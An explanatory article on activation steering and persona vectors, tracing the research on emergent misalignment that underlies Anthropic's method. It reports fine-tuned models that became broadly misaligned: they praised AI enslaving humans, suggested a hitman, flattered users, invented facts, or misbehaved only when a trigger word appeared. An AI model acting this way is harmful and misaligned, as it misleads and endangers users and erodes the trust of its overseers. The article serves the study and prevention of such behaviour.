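# Anthropic's persona vectors and their roots in activation steering and emergent misalignment research

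## How adding a vector to a model's activations changes what it says

Persona vectors are directions in a language model's internal activations that correspond to character traits, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery) or a tendency to make up facts. *Persona vectors* (August 2025) presented them as the work of participants in Anthropic's Fellows program. The research combines two earlier lines of work: activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding numbers to its activations while it runs, and emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it misbehave broadly.

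### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers and uses 1,600 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

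Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another. Attention layers also copy information from one token's stream to another's, so a change at the start of a text can affect words much further on.

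Steering uses this addition. If a researcher adds a vector to the stream at a middle layer, the later layers process it as they would the output of an earlier layer.

Choosing a useful vector relies on the hypothesis that models store concepts as directions. An activation in GPT-2-XL is a point in a space with 1,600 dimensions, and a concept such as love would correspond to roughly the same direction in that space whatever the text is about. Moving the point in that direction should then put more love in the output. Researchers had already been doing arithmetic on word vectors since 2013, and had made generated faces smile by shifting an image model's activations along a "smile" direction. Both methods below start from this hypothesis, though later work has raised doubts about how well it holds for character traits.

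### Activation addition

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, a method for finding such a direction with very little compute.

1. Run the model on the prompt "Love" and record the activations at one layer, for example layer 6. Do the same for "Hate", padding the shorter prompt with spaces if the lengths differ.
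2. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, position by position. The result is the steering vector.
3. Multiply it by a number, the steering coefficient, which sets the strength of the push. Values below 15 are typical.
4. Run the model on a new prompt, such as "I hate you because". When the computation reaches the chosen layer, add the scaled vector to the residual stream at the first few tokens, then let the remaining layers run as usual.

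Steering turned GPT-2-XL's continuation of this prompt from an insult into a declaration of love without changing the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training. Earlier researchers had also steered models with added vectors, but they had to search for each vector by optimization. This method needed only two runs of the model and a subtraction.

The subtraction matters. When the team added a "Love" vector without subtracting "Hate", the model kept insulting the reader. Presumably much of the activation from a one-word prompt has little to do with the word's meaning, and subtracting the activation from a similar prompt cancels that part.

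In the clearest demonstration, Turner and colleagues built a vector from the word "weddings" and a blank space, then added it to GPT-2-XL at different layers. At the best layer, the sixth, more than 90% of the continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector was also fairly selective, cutting the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts a text) by about 12% on sentences related to weddings and leaving it almost unchanged on other sentences. Adding the vector therefore had a different effect from putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence, which helped about as much on the wedding sentences but raised perplexity on the others by 13%.

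At a coefficient of 10, a vector built from "Anger" and "Calm" is nearly ten times as long as the activation already in the residual stream, yet the model surprisingly still writes sentences. The vector's direction seems to be what matters. Turner and colleagues found that the anger vector changed the model's next-token probabilities less than a random vector of the same length did, while making the text angrier.

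The gains were much smaller on a standard toxicity test. The revised paper applied the "Love" minus "Hate" vector to two models from Meta and used an automated scorer to rate their continuations of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts. Average toxicity fell from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 in Llama 3. The rival methods in the comparison did worse, with the best reaching 0.122, but OPT's text became noticeably less fluent with the vector added.

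The method could also fail outright. At a coefficient of 100, a wedding vector broke the model's grammar. A vector meant to install a conditional rule (say a special phrase after the word "goose") produced gibberish. Several vectors that worked in GPT-2-XL, including the anger one, did not work in the first Llama model. Capitalization also mattered, and "anger" minus "calm" in lower case had little effect. One would expect such fragility from a vector based on a single pair of prompts, since it contains every difference between the two, including unwanted ones.

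### Averaging over many pairs

Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, uses hundreds of pairs instead of one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, developed it in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). The conference proceedings list the paper under Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues because its first author then used the name Nina Rimsky.

Their pairs are multiple-choice questions with two answers, A and B, one of which shows the behavior of interest. One question, for instance, proposes to change the model so that it speaks in more slang, and asks whether it consents. Answer A consents and answer B refuses. The researchers run the model on the question twice, once with each letter appended, and record the activation at the letter. The two prompts differ by a single token. For a set of $N$ questions, the steering vector at layer $L$ is

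$$v_L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_L(p_i, c_i^{+}) - a_L(p_i, c_i^{-})\right]$$

where $p_i$ is a question, $c_i^{+}$ is the letter of the answer that shows the behavior, $c_i^{-}$ is the other letter, and $a_L$ is the activation at that letter. An average of differences equals the difference between the averages, so this is a difference of means: the average activation over examples that show a behavior, minus the average over examples that do not.

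The answer letters also affect the activations. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations, those for A and those for B always formed separate clusters, regardless of behavior. Clusters for the behavior itself appeared only about a third of the way through the model's layers. A vector from one question would therefore combine the difference in letter with the difference in behavior, along with anything peculiar to that question.

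A toy example shows how averaging helps. Suppose activations have only two numbers, of which the first tracks sycophancy and the second tracks irrelevant things such as the answer letter. Three contrast pairs might look like this:

| Pair | Sycophantic answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 4) | (3, 1) | (2, 3) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (1, 4) | (3, −2) |
| 3 | (6, 3) | (5, 4) | (1, −1) |
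| Average | (5, 3) | (3, 3) | (2, 0) |

A steering vector from pair 1 alone would be (2, 3), which changes the irrelevant number more than sycophancy. The average of the three differences is (2, 0), which changes only sycophancy, because the differences agree in the first number while their errors in the second have different signs and cancel. Steering an activation of (1, 2) with a coefficient of 1.5 adds (3, 0) and gives (4, 2). A coefficient of −1 gives (−1, 2), which is less sycophantic than the original.

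The numbers in this example were chosen to cancel exactly. With real data some noise remains, but if the errors are independent, it shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so averaging 1,000 pairs leaves about a thirtieth of the noise in a single pair. Averaging does not reduce an error that always points the same way. If the sycophantic answer were always A, the vector would include the whole difference between A and B.

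A vector also tends to steer more reliably when the individual differences roughly agree, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). The paper measures agreement as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector, where 1 means that they point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. For the toy pairs, this average is about 0.7.

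### Steering Llama 2

In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues tested their method on the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. They chose seven behaviors: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), hallucination (making things up), myopic reward (preferring a small benefit now to a larger one later), survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Two of these, sycophancy and hallucination, were later among the three traits that the persona vectors work concentrated on. For each behavior, they used between 290 and 1,000 questions to build the vector and 50 more to test it.

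CAA also adds its vector at every token after the user's prompt, whereas activation addition modified the first tokens of the prompt. The vector therefore keeps influencing the model throughout its response.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, with steering at layer 13 and no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a chat model), the average probability of the answer that matched the behavior changed as follows:

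| Behavior | Coefficient −1 | No steering | Coefficient +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

(Survival instinct is missing because the paper's labels for it seem to run backwards: adding that vector made the model accept being unplugged.)

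Steering changed corrigibility and hallucination substantially in both directions. It had little effect on sycophancy, and adding the sycophancy vector made the sycophantic answer slightly less likely. A system prompt asking for agreeableness worked better, raising the probability of that answer to 0.67, but adding the vector as well lowered it to 0.63. A prompt encouraging hallucination had no useful effect on its own (0.52), but combining it with the vector raised the probability of the hallucinated answer to 0.87.

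The results for sycophancy were somewhat better in free-form answers. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the smaller 7-billion-parameter model called it a great idea with the vector added, and explained why the diet was unhealthy with the vector subtracted. Across 50 test prompts, though, sycophancy rose only slightly, as GPT-4 rated it at 1.26 out of 10 for that model with a coefficient of +1, up from 0.58.

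GPT-4 and human readers both found that the text got worse as the coefficient grew, so the team restricted the range. At a coefficient of 1 or −1, they judged the damage to general ability minor, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. That judgment seems generous. They had cut the questions down to two options, so guessing scores 0.50, and the unsteered 13-billion-parameter model scored only 0.63. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the score to 0.57, and subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered it to 0.58. Each subtraction removed more than a third of the model's margin over guessing, which matters because a developer would use subtraction to suppress an unwanted trait.

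In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) examined this trade-off on the same seven behaviors in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behavior, Raj chose the coefficient with the largest effect that kept the loss of accuracy on MMLU and two other tests within a fixed limit, then checked it on fresh questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings that involved any steering passed, compared with 72.7% at three points and 76.8% at five. The check was strict because it used the pessimistic end of each confidence interval, but some settings that passed still harmed abilities outside the three tests.

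Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, is an alternative to steering. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the same questions and usually got high accuracy on the multiple-choice test. But fine-tuning toward sycophancy did not carry over to free-form answers (GPT-4's rating was 0.00), while the steering vector had some effect on them. Building a vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning took ten minutes on two.

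They also noticed that a steering vector can serve as a detector. Activations aligned with the refusal vector on phrases such as "I cannot help" and pointed away from it where the text described the forbidden act. Vectors taken from Llama 2 before its chat training still steered the chat version, most strongly between layers 10 and 15, which suggests that at least some of these directions survive further training.

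CAA dealt with several weaknesses of activation addition. It averaged over many pairs, which removed much of the noise of a single pair, and it applied the vector throughout the response. It also moved from topics and moods to behaviors that matter for safety, in models already trained for chat. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still uses the core of CAA, building its own vectors as differences of means. But someone had to assemble a new set of questions for every behavior, a step that the persona vectors pipeline later automated. CAA and activation addition also act only while the finished model generates text. They don't change the weights, so the old behavior returns when the vector is removed. Neither paper tried to stop a model from acquiring a bad trait during training.

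## Why narrow fine-tuning can make a model misbehave broadly

Fine-tuning can give a model bad traits that its training data never showed directly. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after they fine-tuned it to write insecure code. They named this emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) added new experiments and reviewed the follow-up work.

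### The insecure code experiment

The training data consisted of 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security vulnerability and didn't mention it. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code in the answer also lets every user of the computer change the copy. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests. But 20% of its answers to eight unrelated questions were also misaligned, compared with 0% before training. Some answers called for AI to enslave humans, and another suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband. A separate GPT-4o judge rated every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, so that gibberish would not count as misbehavior.

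The rate depends heavily on the model and the questions. It reached about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and was close to zero in weaker models. The team had selected the eight questions. On a wider set of 48 fixed in advance, GPT-4o's rate was 6%, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with the same rate on the eight questions can misbehave in different ways.

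Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code model with three controls. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in the same way, so training on code was not enough to cause this. Models trained to comply with harmful requests (jailbreak fine-tuning) did not become misaligned in that way either. The insecure-code model usually still refused openly harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training. The third control kept the same insecure answers but had the user ask for vulnerable code, for example to teach a class, and the broad misalignment did not appear.

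This last control is the most informative because only the request changed. Someone who slips a vulnerability into a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who supplies one for a class is just being helpful. Betley and colleagues therefore proposed that the assistant's perceived intent, not the code alone, causes the effect.

The contrast is harder to find in small models. Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on each version of the data. The insecure-code runs produced 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and the educational runs produced 4.5% to 8.0%. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first training update, which pushed the model slightly harder toward misaligned answers when the code had no educational framing.

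Two of the newer experiments in the *Nature* paper help narrow the cause. In one, the team told GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue almost 15,000 number sequences, deleted the instruction and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the result. The numbers often had bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The new model became misaligned too, most strongly when questions were formatted like the training data.

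The other experiment used a base model, which has been pre-trained to predict large amounts of text but not trained as an assistant. The base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B also became misaligned after training on insecure code, and at a higher rate than the chat version. The model answered everything with code, so the researchers had to put their questions inside a small web application. The absolute rates are uncertain because it was sometimes hard to tell a misaligned answer from an insecure program in that setting. Still, the result counts against the idea that emergent misalignment arises only from how companies train assistants.

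Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early would prevent the problem. Betley and colleagues doubted it, because coding performance was still improving after misalignment set in. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) argues that models master the task first and become misaligned later, through overtraining. It also found consistent misalignment only above 200 billion parameters. But other teams have produced a lot of misalignment in models a tenth that size or smaller by training them on bad advice instead of code.

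### Splitting activations into features

The experiments so far show what goes in and what comes out. To see what fine-tuning changes inside the model, researchers at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and $f_i$ is how active that latent is. Training forces almost all of the $f_i$ to be zero for any given token. One SAE for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has about 131,000 latents, of which about 64 are active at a time.

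An SAE learns its latents without a list of concepts to look for, and researchers label each latent afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most. A difference of means requires examples of the behavior from the start, so researchers can only use it to find directions for behaviors they already have in mind. Once an SAE has found a direction, researchers can use it as a steering vector like any other.

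### OpenAI's persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that training data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. They generated questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of these fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct ones did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model listed robbing a bank first among its ideas for making money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

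They then looked for the cause by model diffing, which means comparing a model's internals before and after fine-tuning:

1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. The team expected the relevant concepts to have formed during pre-training.
2. Run GPT-4o and its misaligned versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and measure how much each latent's average activation rises.
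3. Keep the 1,000 latents that rise most.
4. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of these, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers become incoherent.
5. Keep the ten that most strongly control misalignment, and check that subtracting them makes the misaligned models behave better.

Latent #10, numbered for its rank in step 2, had the strongest effect. In pre-training text, it activates most on quotes from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a villain in fan fiction. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. The team called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The reduction was almost complete for the insecure-code model but not for one trained on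 bad legal advice, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). Adding a single vector can feel like a "blunt instrument", according to the same post, because the steered answers were sometimes incoherent.

Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Which latents become more active depends on the fine-tuning data. Training on obviously wrong answers activates a latent for sarcasm in fiction, while training on subtly wrong answers activates one for understatement. So even in OpenAI's results, a single evil character doesn't explain every case.

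In the explanation Wang and colleagues proposed, a model learns during pre-training to imitate many kinds of people, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad answers reinforces any change that makes those answers more likely, including strengthening a malicious character. That character also behaves badly in other situations, so the model does too. OpenAI suggests predicting the effects of training by asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on" and how that person would act elsewhere.

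Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic later turned this into a general theory in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), which treats each training example as evidence about the assistant's character. Insecure code that nobody requested is evidence of malice or sarcasm, but if the user requests it, the same code is evidence only that the assistant follows instructions. This would explain Betley's third control.

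Some of OpenAI's other results fit this account well. The team trained o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, by reinforcement learning. In this method, a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. When the grader rewarded wrong answers, o3-mini became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. Since a score contains far less information than a written example, the team inferred that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

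The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data in different proportions, the latent became clearly more active at only 5% bad data, while their behavioral test still found 0% misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code.

The misalignment was easy to reverse. Further training on 120 examples of secure code brought it back to about 0% in the insecure-code model, and a similar amount of correct health advice left only 0.5%. We would expect this if the original fine-tuning had strengthened an existing character and left the usual one intact, although some other shallow change might be just as easy to undo.

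The team said that SAEs had let them make progress faster than simpler methods for finding directions would have, and that the relevant latents kept appearing across experiments. They also said this was an easy case, because they already knew what misbehavior to look for, a model could grade it reliably, and the fine-tuning was so short and narrow that misalignment was likely to be among the largest internal changes. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents ranked among the top 100 even when the team measured activations only on the fine-tuning data, but choosing among those 100 by steering still required a test for the known behavior.

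### Looking for the same features in other models

Participants in Anthropic's Fellows program were working on the same idea in May 2025. In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) trained SAEs for two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice. They stopped when they learned of OpenAI's study, and both later coauthored the persona vectors paper. Their partial results agreed with OpenAI's. The latents that shifted most included ones for evil jailbreak characters, psychological manipulation, fictional villains and sarcasm. Removing ten such latents from one layer substantially reduced misalignment in each model but did not eliminate it.

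Arditi and Chen also found that the same latents became more active after training on *good* medical advice, though less so than after bad advice. The persona explanation doesn't predict this. They guessed, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses these latents and that any further fine-tuning slightly weakens that suppression.

A latent that rises after fine-tuning need not cause anything, of course. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, identified this as a weakness of OpenAI's earlier method, which tested only the latents that had changed most. Their alternative works within a single model. They collected 35 pairs of answers, one aligned and one misaligned, to the same prompts, and estimated how much each latent contributed to each answer:

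$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

The vector $g$ is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer, so the first factor (with its minus sign) measures how much more likely the answer becomes as the activation moves along the latent's direction. The second factor measures how much further the activation $a$ extends in that direction than the average activation $\bar{a}$ does. A latent scores highly if it could promote the answer and is active. Subtracting the aligned answer's score from the misaligned answer's score isolates the latents that matter for misalignment.

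More of the top 100 latents chosen this way could steer misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The top latent responds to outraged political writing, and steering with it raised misalignment by 53%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature, which sounds more like a tone than a character. It was also the top latent in a second model, which validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, so one direction can affect two traits that most people would consider separate.

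*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough search in open models for latents that induce misalignment, covering four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same field, which cancels out the kind of general rise that had puzzled Arditi and Chen. About 20% of the latents they selected for steering could induce misalignment. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Latents picked at random from those that had shifted most did almost nothing. How far a latent had shifted did not predict how well it steered, which supports the criticism of OpenAI's first method.

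They then searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the harmful latents. Many were about villains, manipulation and domination, while others only shared a mocking tone. This fits the claim that the characters come from pre-training, but the evidence is indirect. The companies have not published their training data, so the team used a public collection instead. Also, a document that activates a latent did not necessarily create it.

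Fine-tuning on the human-written documents did not produce coherent misalignment, but fine-tuning on new question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents did, at a rate of up to 10.4%. In the same model, pairs based on random documents produced a rate of 4.0%. Both the content and the form of the training data therefore matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the role of assistant, which would require examples of an assistant talking that way.

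### One direction or several

If fine-tuning strengthens something already in the model, different kinds of bad data might strengthen the same thing. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues reported this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). According to Wang and colleagues' description of the study, Soligo's team took the difference of means between a model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding the resulting vector to a normal model made it misaligned, and removing the direction from many misaligned models made them less so. Vectors from models trained on different datasets were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

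In a 2026 paper, the same group argued that a model learns general misalignment because it is easier to learn than bad behavior confined to one subject. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes their reasons: the general solution is more stable, reaches a lower loss and has more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pre-training text. This offers a reason why a model doesn't just learn to give bad medical advice, which the persona explanation leaves open.

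The direction may be less universal than it first seemed. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, point out that the datasets behind the original result all consist of advice. They extracted directions from models trained on other kinds of data and compared them:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
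| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it *more* misaligned. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) found in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* that three misaligned 3-billion-parameter models relied partly on the same attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer). The same limitation applies to this finding, because all three models had learned from bad advice.

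Li and colleagues propose a simpler account, in which misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the activation for each test prompt lay from the average activation for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the advice datasets, but not for insecure code, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer. When the researchers instead told a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference. They concluded that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona.

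This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't make a model evil everywhere. It seems to be weaker evidence against the claim that fine-tuning strengthens harmful characters mainly in contexts like the training data. Betley's team had already trained models that misbehaved only when a trigger word appeared, and their number-sequence model misbehaved only when the format of the questions resembled its training data. Distance from the training data can also predict where a model will misbehave without explaining why training on bad medical advice would lead it to praise dictators.

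Nadaf tested the persona explanation more directly, by finding the relevant directions before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through the Qwen model twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected only the described speaker. The resulting directions overlapped strongly across four subjects, including code. Removing them from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misalignment.

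Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior. This left it with nothing to generalize, so the 0% result is weaker evidence than it looks. The result from adding the directions doesn't have this problem, but it comes from one model.

### Damage to the characters themselves

A rival explanation is that fine-tuning damages the model's general ability to play characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked four models to answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different people, ten times each. After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose one of the two ends of the scale 19% of the time before this training, 73% after it, and 48% after training on secure code instead. Across the models, the average answers of different characters moved 70% further apart, and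 the consistency of repeated answers by the same character fell by 75%. Costa and Vicente reported 55% and 65% for a slightly different set of models when they presented the work at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

Much of this is a side effect of fine-tuning in general, since fine-tuning on secure code alone reduced consistency by 60%. A more specific finding is that the misaligned models still scored high on care and fairness, whereas the original models' scores on both dropped when they played toxic characters. This is hard to explain by the selection of a toxic character alone.

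Costa and Vicente now say that collapse can happen alongside a shift toward darker characters. They also looked for collapse in the activations of a large Qwen model. If the characters are blurring together, the differences between 1,000 of them should spread over fewer directions. At the last layer, the effective number of directions fell by 10.5%, about seven percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra drop was only half a percentage point.

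## What Anthropic's persona vectors do and what was new in them

Five people wrote the persona vectors paper. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and Owain Evans had already worked on emergent misalignment, which Evans helped discover. The other two were Henry Sleight and Jack Lindsey, who mentored the project. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge earlier feedback from Evans and Lindsey on OpenAI's study.

The team worked with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to Anthropic, they focused on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) and also tested politeness, apathy, humor and optimism.

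### From a description to a vector

The pipeline starts from the name of a trait and a short description of it, and the rest is automatic. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and several later papers describe the steps:

1. A language model reads the description and writes pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. It also writes questions that are likely to bring the trait out, and a rubric for scoring the answers.
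2. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. A judge model gives each response a trait expression score from 0 to 100, and the pipeline discards responses that don't match their prompt.
4. The pipeline records the target model's activations and averages them over the tokens of each response.
5. It subtracts the average for responses without the trait from the average for responses with it.
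6. The researchers try the resulting vector at different layers and keep the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the vector for trait $t$ at layer $\ell$ as

$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x \in D_t^+} h_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x \in D_t^-} h_\ell(x)$$

where $D_t^+$ is the set of responses that show the trait, $D_t^-$ is the set of responses that don't, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the average activation over the tokens of response $x$. This is the same subtraction as in CAA, but CAA reads a single activation at the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Here the activations come from whole responses that the model wrote itself, which is closer to how people would meet the trait in practice.

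Step 3 is needed because a model told to be evil doesn't always comply, and its refusals would otherwise be averaged with the evil responses. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses the original cut-off, keeping a response only if GPT-4.1-mini scores it at least 50 for both the trait and coherence. The pipeline fails if no responses pass. When Zeng and colleagues asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to be evil, it refused, so they had no evil responses to average.

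The procedure otherwise needs little data or compute, and it still works fairly well when a small model writes the prompts. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used five pairs of system prompts and 400 responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In *PERSONA* (2026), four different models wrote the prompts for vectors that steered Llama 3 8B. The vectors scored 9.60 on a personality benchmark when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts and 8.93 when a Qwen model with about a billion parameters did. On the same benchmark, activation addition scored 8.20 and prompting alone scored 8.39.

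The persona vectors team tested whether a vector controls its trait by adding it to the model's activations. The evil vector made the model talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent facts.

### Reading a trait before the model answers

A persona vector can also measure a trait without changing anything. The measurement is a projection, which is how far an activation $a$ extends along the vector $v$:

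$$\text{projection} = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line is the length of the vector. Suppose activations have only two numbers and the sycophancy vector is (3, 4), which has length 5. Three prompts might then give these readings:

| Activation at the end of the prompt | Calculation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
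| (1, 2) | (3 + 8) / 5 | 2.2 |
| (4, 3) | (12 + 12) / 5 | 4.8 |
| (8, −6) | (24 − 24) / 5 | 0 |

We expect the most flattery after the second prompt. The third activation is the longest, but it is at right angles to the vector, so its projection is zero.

For monitoring, the team measured the projection at the last token of the prompt, as Lambert explains. At that point the model has processed the whole prompt but hasn't started its response, so a developer could still intervene. The team tested this with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, each combined with various user questions. For all three traits, higher projections were associated with responses that showed more of the trait.

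This was a fairly easy test because the system prompts were deliberately varied in how strongly they encouraged the trait, and a person could have ranked many of them by reading them. Monitoring would be more useful where a shift is harder to see in the text, for example when a model drifts slowly over a long conversation.

It is also not obvious why the readings work, since the vectors come from text that already shows the trait, while the readings are taken at the last token of the prompt, before any such text. In Anthropic's summary for an online forum, the researchers say the mechanism is unclear. They suspect that a persona persists over many tokens, so its recent expression predicts whether it will be expressed soon after.

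### Subtracting a trait after training

Projections can also track how fine-tuning changes a model. The team built datasets that give models bad traits, including one made up only of math questions with wrong answers. Models trained on that dataset became more evil and sycophantic and hallucinated more. Across the datasets, the change in a trait after fine-tuning correlated strongly with how far the model's activations had shifted along the matching persona vector.

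The obvious remedy is inference-time steering, which subtracts the vector whenever the trained model generates text. In the example above, subtracting half of (3, 4) from the activation (4, 3) gives (2.5, 1) and lowers the projection from 4.8 to 2.3. Steering reduced the bad traits but also made the models less capable, much as subtracting CAA vectors had lowered Llama 2's MMLU scores. A difference of means probably includes more than the trait, and inference-time steering subtracts the rest along with it at every token, even where the trait was never a problem.

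### Adding a trait during training to keep it out

The team's other remedy, preventative steering, counterintuitively adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. If becoming more evil would make the training answers more likely, fine-tuning normally changes the weights in that direction. Preventative steering works because the added vector already pushes the model that way, so the weights don't have to change to produce the same effect.

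Suppose a model's average projection on the evil vector is 1, and the model would be most likely to produce the training answers at 3. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the projection reaches 3, where it stays. If the researchers instead add enough of the vector throughout training to raise the projection by 2, it is 3 from the start, and training doesn't push the weights in this direction. Once they remove the vector, the projection falls back to 1.

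By the same reasoning, subtracting the vector during training should backfire, because the weights would have to compensate. Nadaf describes an experiment by another team, consistent with this, in which steering a model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning raised its misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, while steering with a random vector of the same length lowered it.

Preventative steering limited the growth of bad traits in the team's experiments, and Anthropic reported "little-to-no degradation" in capabilities, as measured by MMLU. One reader of the announcement doubted the capabilities claim. The reader estimated from Anthropic's chart for evil that a steering coefficient of 1.0 cut the trait from about 90% to about 50%, but also lowered the MMLU score from about 58% to about 50%.

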